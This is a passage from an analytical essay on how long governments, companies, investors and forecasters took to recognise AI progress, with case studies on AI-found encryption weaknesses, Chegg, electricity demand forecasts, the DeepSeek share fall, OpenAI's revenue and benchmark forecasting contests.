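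It is unclear what officials knew when they acted against Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the model had not seriously alarmed officials, and that they were punishing a company they were already feuding with over military use. The models returned after 19 days, which fits either account, since Anthropic could have fixed a real problem or the alarm could have been false.

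The government has not published enough to settle the matter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a national security law publication, also calls the result a licensing system in practice. The June measures show that the government could act within days, but they are poor evidence of how fast it recognized a change in AI ability, because it can have other motives for an order against one company.

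Intelligence officials were at least saying publicly that their timetable had changed. On June 22, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a statement of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months".

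### The cryptography warning

Governments had already prepared for a different threat to encryption, the quantum computer. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, and they depend on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Planners expected both methods to stay safe until someone built a large quantum computer. As a hedge, the US standards agency, NIST, had published post-quantum standards based on different problems. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had required federal agencies to switch by 2030 instead of 2035, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

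Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, was a public sign that AI might be the nearer threat. Researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but both were substantial advances in code-breaking.

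Officials were learning more in private talks between the administration and the laboratories, which VandeHei dates to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

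The critical discovery seems to have come in the fall. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the New York Times reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. In a less specific joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" and had promptly told the US government. They are withholding the exact dates.

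The government's first response may have been secret. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's since November, both at the NSA's request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes such accounts.

On December 2, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies endorsed a faster switch the same day (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security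 to 2027*).

If the reported dates are right, the NSA accepted the discovery within weeks at most and took one to two months to warn the public. The delay is about four months if counted from Anthropic's July publication, but July is probably too early to start counting, since those attacks worked on one proposed scheme and one weakened cipher.

Not everyone who needed the information got it as quickly as the government did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse also had to explain that it was unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards that Anthropic had published three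 days earlier. Otto's report on the NSA's warning had connected the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a possibility that makes the discovery harder to date. If it did, the agency learned from the laboratories' disclosure only that other people could now find them. The delay would then measure how long the NSA took to conclude that the weaknesses would not stay secret.

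The companies changed their dates more than governments did. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, but its statement of December 3 included no dates. Britain kept its existing target, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse insisted that the deadline was not optional. The United States had already decided before the warning that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1.

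### Why the response was faster

The response was probably shorter mainly because governments had already prepared for current encryption to fail. In December 2026 the remedy, post-quantum encryption, was already available and had standards and deadlines. Whitehouse estimated that it already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Governments had expected quantum computers to cause the failure, but the same remedy applied to the actual cause. After GPT-3, by contrast, European lawmakers had to decide what a general-purpose model was, who should be responsible for it and what its developer should have to do.

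The evidence was also unusually easy to judge, because a mathematician can check an attack on a cipher. By comparison, nobody could have proved in 2020 that GPT-3 would matter to employers or schools. The NSA had the expertise to check the attack and was directly responsible for the systems at risk. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to handle such a crisis.

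Another reason is that the laboratories came forward. They needed the government's help to tell the whole internet to upgrade, and a warning about other people's encryption does less damage to an AI company than a warning about its own product. Such disclosures may not continue. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters report that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research by AI companies. According to Faisal, the proposals include security clearances for researchers and a right for the NSA to see significant findings first. Early access would help the agency notice the next weakness, but strict limits would leave fewer people looking for it. Soghoian thinks telling laboratories to stop this research is unwise and doubts that it would work.

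### The delay built into annual reports

Most official assessments of AI come from reports with fixed publication dates, not from urgent private calls. If a yearly report stops taking new evidence two months before publication, a change just before the cutoff reaches readers after two months and a change just after it reaches them after fourteen, so the average delay is eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in those eight months.

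Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit. The first edition was finished on December 5, 2024, and published on January 29, 2025. In between, OpenAI announced early results for o3, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, added a note about them. DeepSeek's R1 appeared nine days before publication. The second edition came out in February 2026. Between the two editions, according to Bengio and colleagues, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour.

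Some of the delay comes from outside review, which makes the report more credible. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations then reviewed it, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. A government that distrusts AI companies may accept a finding from this process that it would reject from a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

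Bengio's team decided that a yearly report was too slow and published interim updates on October 15 and November 25, 2025. The benefit depends on the gaps between publications. A long gap catches more events and also keeps each of them waiting longer, so for events spread evenly over time

average wait = (sum of squared gaps) / (2 × sum of gaps)

Without the updates, the 370-day gap between editions would have meant an average wait of 185 days. The updates split it into gaps of 259, 41 and 70 days, which reduced the average wait to about 100 days. Two evenly spaced updates would have reduced it to about 62. These figures leave out the time between the cutoff and publication. They also slightly overstate the benefit of the updates, because the second covered safeguards rather than what models could do.

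Agencies can report outside their annual cycle when something is urgent. The NCSC surveys threats once a year in documents such as *Understanding the threat* (2026), yet it briefed journalists on the encryption discovery a day after the NSA's warning. Annual reporting is a bigger problem for gradual changes, such as faster progress, because no single day seems to justify an emergency statement.

### Have government delays shortened?

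| Evidence | Government | First substantial step | Months | First binding measure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | EU | Draft duties, May 2022 | 23 | AI Act duties, August 2025 | 62 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Britain | Taskforce, April 2023 | 5 | None | – |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | United States | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 8 | Reporting duty, by January 2024 | 14 |
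| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | United States | Executive order, June 2026 | 2 | Export controls, June 2026 | 2 |
| Encryption weaknesses, reportedly October 2026 | United States | Public warning, December 2026 | 2 | None yet | – |

Governments took their first steps sooner each time, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT to Mythos Preview. With only three episodes, that order would arise by chance one time in six even if there were no trend. Much of the apparent improvement also comes from the change in the kind of action down the table, from European legislation to American executive action. A law that covers 27 countries takes longer than an executive order.

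The only useful like-for-like comparison is between two executive orders on AI. An American president signed the first eleven months after ChatGPT and the second about two months after Mythos Preview. If the second count starts from the safety report's account of cyber operations in February 2026, the gap is four months, which is still much shorter than eleven. But by 2026 the government had been arguing about AI oversight for several years, and the newer threat fell clearly within the work of its security agencies. The second order also partly rebuilt a source of information that the same administration had abolished in 2025.

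The table leaves out changes that produced no clear response, the most important being the arrival of reasoning models. Governments did react to DeepSeek in early 2025, and Australia, for example, barred its products from government devices. But their stated concern was the security of data held by a Chinese company. It is hard to find a government that changed a plan at that time because reasoning models had added a new source of AI progress.

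The US government now seems to recognize AI threats to national security faster than it recognized the importance of ChatGPT, especially when laboratories bring it the evidence. The evidence that lawmaking has sped up is much weaker, since the AI Act is the only new statute in the table.

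## How long did firms, investors and power planners take?

Listed companies report results every quarter, and American power planners file demand forecasts every year, so both leave dated statements of what they expected. As with a laboratory's first model, a statement shows only that managers had accepted a change by that date, possibly earlier. Investors reveal their beliefs sooner, through share prices, but a price movement does not show which belief has changed.

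### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, charged students up to $19.95 a month for homework answers and help from experts. Its plan depended on students continuing to pay for answers. Kruppa (2024) reports in *How ChatGPT Brought Down an Online Education Giant* that around 2022, employees asked for resources to automate answers with AI, and Chegg's leaders at first refused. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some employees thought Chegg was safe because the chatbot made up so many answers.

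On February 6, 2023, on Chegg's *CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, an analyst asked whether ChatGPT was affecting subscriptions. Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive, replied, "We've seen nothing." He had some evidence. The semester's three biggest days for new accounts had already passed without a noticeable drop. Chegg had also compared ChatGPT with its own service and found that it could provide perhaps 6 percent of what Chegg did, and got about half of that wrong. The company forecast revenue of $745 million to $760 million for the year.

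Rosensweig also assumed that OpenAI would have to start charging for ChatGPT: "They can't run it if it's free." Five days earlier, OpenAI had announced a paid version and promised to keep the free one. The comparison of answers soon went out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Kruppa reports that some of its answers scored higher than those of Chegg's own experts in Chegg's internal evaluations.

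Chegg's shares fell by as much as 23 percent the day after the February call. Investors may have seen the danger before the company did. Benzinga quotes an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler who already considered ChatGPT a risk to Chegg's pricing. But the revenue forecast was also well below the $818 million analysts had expected (Business Insider, *Chegg plunges 23% as it shrugs off the threat of ChatGPT*, 2023), and that alone could explain a large fall.

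Chegg (2023) told investors on May 1 that student interest in ChatGPT had spiked since March and was now slowing its growth in new customers. The company stopped forecasting beyond the next quarter, and its shares fell 48 percent in a day. The warning came five months after ChatGPT's release but only about two months after sign-ups changed. Managers had accepted the threat by April, when they announced CheggMate, a study assistant built on GPT-4.

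There was no warning in Chegg's revenue, because a subscription business loses revenue slowly when sign-ups fall. First-quarter revenue even beat the company's forecast. Rosensweig said that students stayed for a little over five months on average, so suppose that a fifth of subscribers leave each month and new ones normally replace them. If sign-ups fall by 20 percent, the number of subscribers is only 4 percent lower after one month and about 10 percent lower after three. If the fall comes in the last month of a quarter, that quarter's revenue drops by little more than 1 percent.

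Chegg also had another explanation for its weak numbers. It had been losing subscribers since early 2022, which it blamed on about 1.5 million students leaving American higher education. Its market research was reassuring too, since 85 percent of students said they would prefer to have human experts involved in their study support. But that spring, researchers at the University of Illinois found that students in an introductory programming course had overwhelmingly switched from sites like Chegg to ChatGPT.

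The delay was expensive because Chegg committed $150 million to buying back its own shares in the first quarter of 2023, shortly before they lost almost half their value. But noticing sooner would probably not have saved the business. Chegg responded quickly, and later used AI to produce answers at about a quarter of the cost of human ones, but students could still get answers elsewhere for free. By November 2024 it had lost more than half a million subscribers. In October 2025 it cut 45 percent of its staff. *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* (Lutz, 2025) reports that the company blamed AI and a sharp drop in visitors from Google. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, down 40 percent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

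### Electricity forecasts

Power planners had much longer than Chegg to prepare for AI, but they needed the time because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. American electricity use grew by only 0.2 percent a year in the 2010s, and planners had come to expect roughly flat demand. Each year they file forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the consultancy Grid Strategies adds these up. The table uses its totals for growth in summer peak load, the highest demand the grid must meet at any one time, from *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025).

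| Year of forecast | Expected growth in peak load over five years (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 64 |
| 2025 | 166 |

Grid Strategies declared the end of flat demand in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. John Wilson, who works on the compilations, told Latitude Media that the 38 gigawatts forecast that year had seemed "huge". AI was only part of the reason. In the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, new factories and the switch from other fuels to electricity mattered about as much as data centers.

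Much of the increase the table shows for 2025 was already visible in 2024. That year Grid Strategies also reviewed utilities' other planning documents and found another 61 gigawatts of likely growth that had not reached the FERC filings, according to Utility Dive. Added to the 64 gigawatts in the table, that makes about 125 gigawatts for 2024. Anyone who relied only on the FERC filings therefore saw roughly 60 percent of the 2025 jump a year late.

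Data centers account for about 90 of the 166 gigawatts of growth in the 2025 five-year forecast. The 2022 forecast was for 24 gigawatts and did not list data centers separately, so their share of the 142-gigawatt increase between the two forecasts is less certain. They account for 90 gigawatts of the increase (63 percent) if the 2022 forecast included no data center growth, and 66 gigawatts (46 percent) if it consisted entirely of data center growth. The share due to AI is unknown because no public utility forecast separates AI from other computing.

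By 2025, planners were probably overestimating demand. Wilson and colleagues compared the 90 gigawatts with outside estimates, including one of 65 gigawatts based on expected chip shipments, and concluded that utilities were overstating data center growth by about 25 gigawatts. The forecasts also implied that new customers would draw 96 percent of their maximum power on average, while large data centers served by the utility Dominion in Virginia averaged 82 percent.

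Connection requests can overstate future demand, partly because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. The utility AEP had requests for 190 gigawatts in its connection queue, about five times the size of its whole system, but customers had made financial commitments for only 24 gigawatts (S&P Global, 2025). AEP bases its forecast on the commitments, which makes the forecast more reliable but means AEP has to wait longer for the information.

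Consumption has so far grown much more slowly than planners expected. Their 2025 forecasts implied growth of 5.7 percent a year until 2030. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports a government forecast of 2.2 percent growth in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027. If that forecast is right, consumption would have to grow by over 8 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the level planners predicted. The last decade in which American electricity use grew that fast on average was the 1950s.

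Low consumption could still reflect real demand, though, because data centers cannot use power that nobody can supply. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates more than 80 percent of the large new customers seeking connections in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030. PJM, the largest American grid operator, fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needed to meet its reliability requirement for 2028–29, according to EconoTimes (December 2, 2026). Planners may have been right about how much power AI companies wanted but too optimistic about how fast anyone could build.

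Three regional grid operators set peak hourly load records in the summer of 2026, but Industrial Info Resources' *All-Time Hot Summer Causes Three RTOs to Set Peak Hourly Load Records* (2026) attributes them to the heat, so these records do not settle the question either.

### DeepSeek and chip shares

Investors in chip makers reacted within weeks to evidence that seemed to threaten demand for computing power. DeepSeek published its V3 model on December 26, 2024. The technical report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of processor time at an assumed $2 an hour. This figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025.

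On January 27, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its value, or $589 billion. No company had ever lost more market value in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that other chip companies fell too, Broadcom by over 19 percent and TSMC by more than 15 percent.

By then the cost figure had been public for 32 days, and R1 had been out for seven. DeepSeek's chatbot had just reached the top of Apple's US App Store, so investors may have been reacting to its popularity as much as to either technical report. Specialists who read the V3 report in December knew the figure about a month earlier, but they could not have known when other investors would start to care.

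Investors seem to have questioned two assumptions. The first was that only companies with enormous budgets could build a model close to the best. DeepSeek had weakened that assumption, although its published costs understated what a newcomer would have to spend. The second was that AI companies would keep buying more chips, which does not depend on any one model being expensive. If the cost of an answer falls by 90 percent, total spending still rises when people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Reasoning models also do more computation per answer, a practice the industry calls test-time scaling. Nvidia made this point on the day of the fall, calling DeepSeek's work "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling".

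The share fall was a false alarm about demand for chips, which kept growing. Nvidia's data center revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, the day before the fall, and $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended nine months later. In November 2025, Wilson and colleagues counted 16 American data centers of a gigawatt or more that developers planned to open in 2026 and 2027. About half were already under construction.

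The investors' reaction could still have been reasonable. Suppose they thought a collapse in chip demand would halve Nvidia's value. A 17 percent fall would then mean they had raised their estimate of the chance of a collapse by about 34 percentage points, a large change but well short of certainty. A company that had canceled its chip orders because the share price fell would have made a much bigger bet on the same evidence.

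### OpenAI's revenue in late 2026

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI's revenue fell short of its own plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, as described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

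These numbers imply that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. If its revenue was on plan at the end of September, the company was counting on 25 percent growth in two months, or about 40 percent a quarter. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its growth between the second and third quarters at 50 percent, so the plan was ambitious but not absurd.

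The failed assumption was about customers. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and said customers had not increased their spending. Forlini also describes stronger competition, with Anthropic well established among business customers and Google's new Neon model gaining market share. OpenAI's flat revenue is therefore poor evidence that AI progress, or even total spending on AI, had slowed. Investors still sold AI shares when the report appeared on December 4. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent. Nvidia fell 8 percent, although its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

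An outsider could easily have dated the failure too early. In October, investor documents put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $50 billion, about $20 billion below press figures at the time. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the gap to different counting methods. Someone who compared the earlier press figure with November's $50 billion without adjusting for those methods would have inferred a fall of almost 30 percent when revenue was flat.

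OpenAI probably recognized the slowdown in less than two months, since managers could compare sales with targets during the quarter. Its response is harder to date. It had already reduced the amount and the valuation it was seeking in a funding round, but no public evidence links that decision to the slowdown. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which gives it time to see whether growth returns. OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing" and points out that revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, but that growth came before the reported stall.

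### Signals that came too late

| Who | Evidence available | Accepted by | Months | What probably made them notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | ChatGPT, November 2022 | April 2023 | 5 | New sign-ups and internal tests |
| US power planners | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Partly in 2023, more fully by late 2024 | 12–24 | Customers' requests for power |
| Chip investors | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | January 2025 (a false alarm about demand) | 1 | A competitor's popular product |
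| OpenAI | Sales data, from October 2026 | November 2026 | Under 2 | Revenue below internal targets |

The delay for power planners is the least certain, because ChatGPT's release showed that many people wanted to use AI but not how much electricity AI would need. The delay would be shorter if counted from the first large requests for power instead of from that release.

Revenue was a fairly quick signal for OpenAI, which sells partly by usage and could track sales during the quarter. Chegg's revenue and total subscriber count changed too late to be leading indicators. Electricity consumption lags even further, because a data center adds to it only after being built and connected. Planners who waited for consumption to rise would have had no time left to build power plants.

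Share prices move quickly but are hard to interpret. Chegg's shares fell in February 2023, when the company was right to worry, and Nvidia's fell in January 2025, when demand for its chips was about to grow. A manager could not have used the size of the fall to tell these cases apart. A fall is more useful as a reason to ask which assumption investors doubt and test it directly.

New sign-ups and requests for power were both earlier signals. Chegg's sign-ups were reliable but changed only once students had begun to leave. Requests for power come years before the demand but are less reliable. Most of the capacity in AEP's queue had no financial commitment behind it.

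Testing a competitor's product can give an even earlier warning, because a firm can do it before any customer leaves. Chegg's comparison with ChatGPT was reassuring, but it was out of date within six weeks, when GPT-4 appeared. A firm that relies on such a test has to repeat it whenever a better model comes out, and should treat a free product as a threat even if its answers are slightly worse than the firm's own.

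## How wrong were the forecasts, and how quickly were they corrected?

Companies usually reveal their assumptions about AI only indirectly, through revenue guidance or capacity plans. Forecasting contests and surveys leave a better record, because people commit to a number and a date that anyone can check later. When the same people forecast again, the record also shows whether they learned from their mistakes.

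### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part on the forecasting platform Hypermind, for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether each result fell within the range they had considered likely.

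The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025, a pace that surprised Steinhardt. On June 30, 2022, Google reported that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 percent, a level the forecasters had not expected for almost three more years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (percent) | Result (percent) |
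|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Only the robustness benchmark came in below the forecast. How the MATH forecast was judged depended partly on luck. If Google had released its results a day later, the record would still have been about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

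Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared forecasts from several groups after the second year, when the best scores had reached 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Both results fell near the middle of the personal forecast distributions that Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, did slightly better. Its record on AI questions from 2019 was weaker. Open Philanthropy (2023), the funder that commissioned those questions, found that Metaculus's forecasts had only narrowly beaten chance.

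Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Their MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year running, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt to prepare it. Their median was 72.5 percent, but Steinhardt had already estimated that combining two published methods would give 74.2 percent, so they could have caught the mistake without predicting any new invention. Part of their apparent overconfidence may have come from the platform, which in some cases limited how wide a range they could enter.

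Steinhardt also examined a larger tournament from 2022, in which AI specialists competed with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones. In the first round the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 percent. They raised their forecasts in the second round, after Minerva, but Steinhardt still ranked them below the specialists.

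Later results supported that ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7 percent, while specialists had given them 24.6 percent. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent.

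The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not occur.

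Effort may explain some of the improvement after the first year. AI experts did fairly well when they had to write down numbers and had a small incentive to be right. Steinhardt had earlier thought they were even worse forecasters than the contestants, but he had based this on hallway conversations. A company that plans around its engineers' casual opinions may therefore be getting worse forecasts than the same engineers could give.

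### The record since 2025

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a realistic possibility. Critics accused him of accepting AI executives' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded the article's expectations and others from the following months, and found that many had predicted slower progress than occurred.

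Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
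| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panelists: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030, and even that forecast was more optimistic than those of most of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected scores of at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

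The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a time horizon forecast that is especially revealing because the panelists made it so late. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The experts' and superforecasters' medians therefore allowed for almost no further progress in the remaining seven months.

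Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings. Over the eight and a half months from the start of the survey to the end of the year, that is one doubling every seven months, the long-run pace METR had published in 2025. So most of the panel seems to have been planning on the old trend in spring 2026, although a few may have reached similar numbers another way. Todd forecast 6 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months.

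Median forecasts also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An organization that copies only the median into its plan leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

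Not every forecast underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. About eight months after the survey, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year further off. The survey group also came close on a test of machine learning research, but underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points and AI companies' revenue by almost half.

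These respondents were mostly junior and had volunteered through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Optimism alone does not explain their accuracy, since those who expected such AI later predicted the benchmark results at least as well.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054, roughly 29 years away. AI appears to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other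 open problems.

Later forecasts were closer but still underestimated the pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have corrected that assumption, because the assumption was about what the scores meant.

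Earlier surveys had no such consistent bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one from 2016, in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. It grades 12 of those predictions. Six were too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside the experts' 90 percent range.

Researchers sometimes revise their long-range forecasts by a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. But the wording of a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either date.

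LEAP's participants changed their broader views less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes may be too small, but AI's impact also depends on how people adopt it, so a surprising benchmark score need not change the rating much.

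### Two reasons for forecasting too slowly

Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older, slower trend would return. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasting a pace halfway between two possible trends is sensible at first. In the earlier example of a model with a one-hour horizon, suppose the planner thinks doubling times of seven and four months are equally likely. The halfway pace is about 0.2 doublings a month, or one doubling every 5.1 months. After two years, the halfway forecast will be wrong by a factor of 2.4 whichever trend is right, while a forecast based on the wrong trend would be off by a factor of 5.9.

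The hedge becomes harder to justify as evidence arrives. Suppose the newest model always lands exactly on the fast trend, and that models typically scatter around their trend by half a doubling (one standard deviation). With even odds at the start, the odds in favor of the fast trend after *t* months are

odds = exp(g² / 2s²), where g = t × (1/4 − 1/7) and s = 0.5

Here g is the gap between the two trends, measured in doublings, and s is the scatter.

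| Months | Slow trend (hours) | Halfway forecast (hours) | Fast trend (hours) | Fast trend divided by halfway forecast | Justified confidence in the fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 55 percent |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 70 percent |
| 12 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 8 | 1.6 | 96 percent |
| 24 | 10.8 | 26 | 64 | 2.4 | Over 99 percent |

In month 3, equal weights are nearly right and hedging adds little error. By month 12, the planner should be 96 percent confident in the fast trend. A planner who updates the horizon to 8 hours but still assumes the halfway pace will expect it to reach 41 hours in month 24, when it will actually be 64 hours. A planner who never revised the original forecast will expect 26 hours.

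Real forecasters have a harder task than this planner, who knows when the new trend would have begun and how fast it would be. Todd had to estimate both from noisy data, which is also the difficulty with formal tests for a change of pace. Todd had stopped splitting the difference by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

Todd's other mistake was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. When a low score grows exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is comparable to a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent in the first period and expects two more points in each later period will forecast 12 percent after five periods, but the score will reach 64 percent if it keeps doubling.

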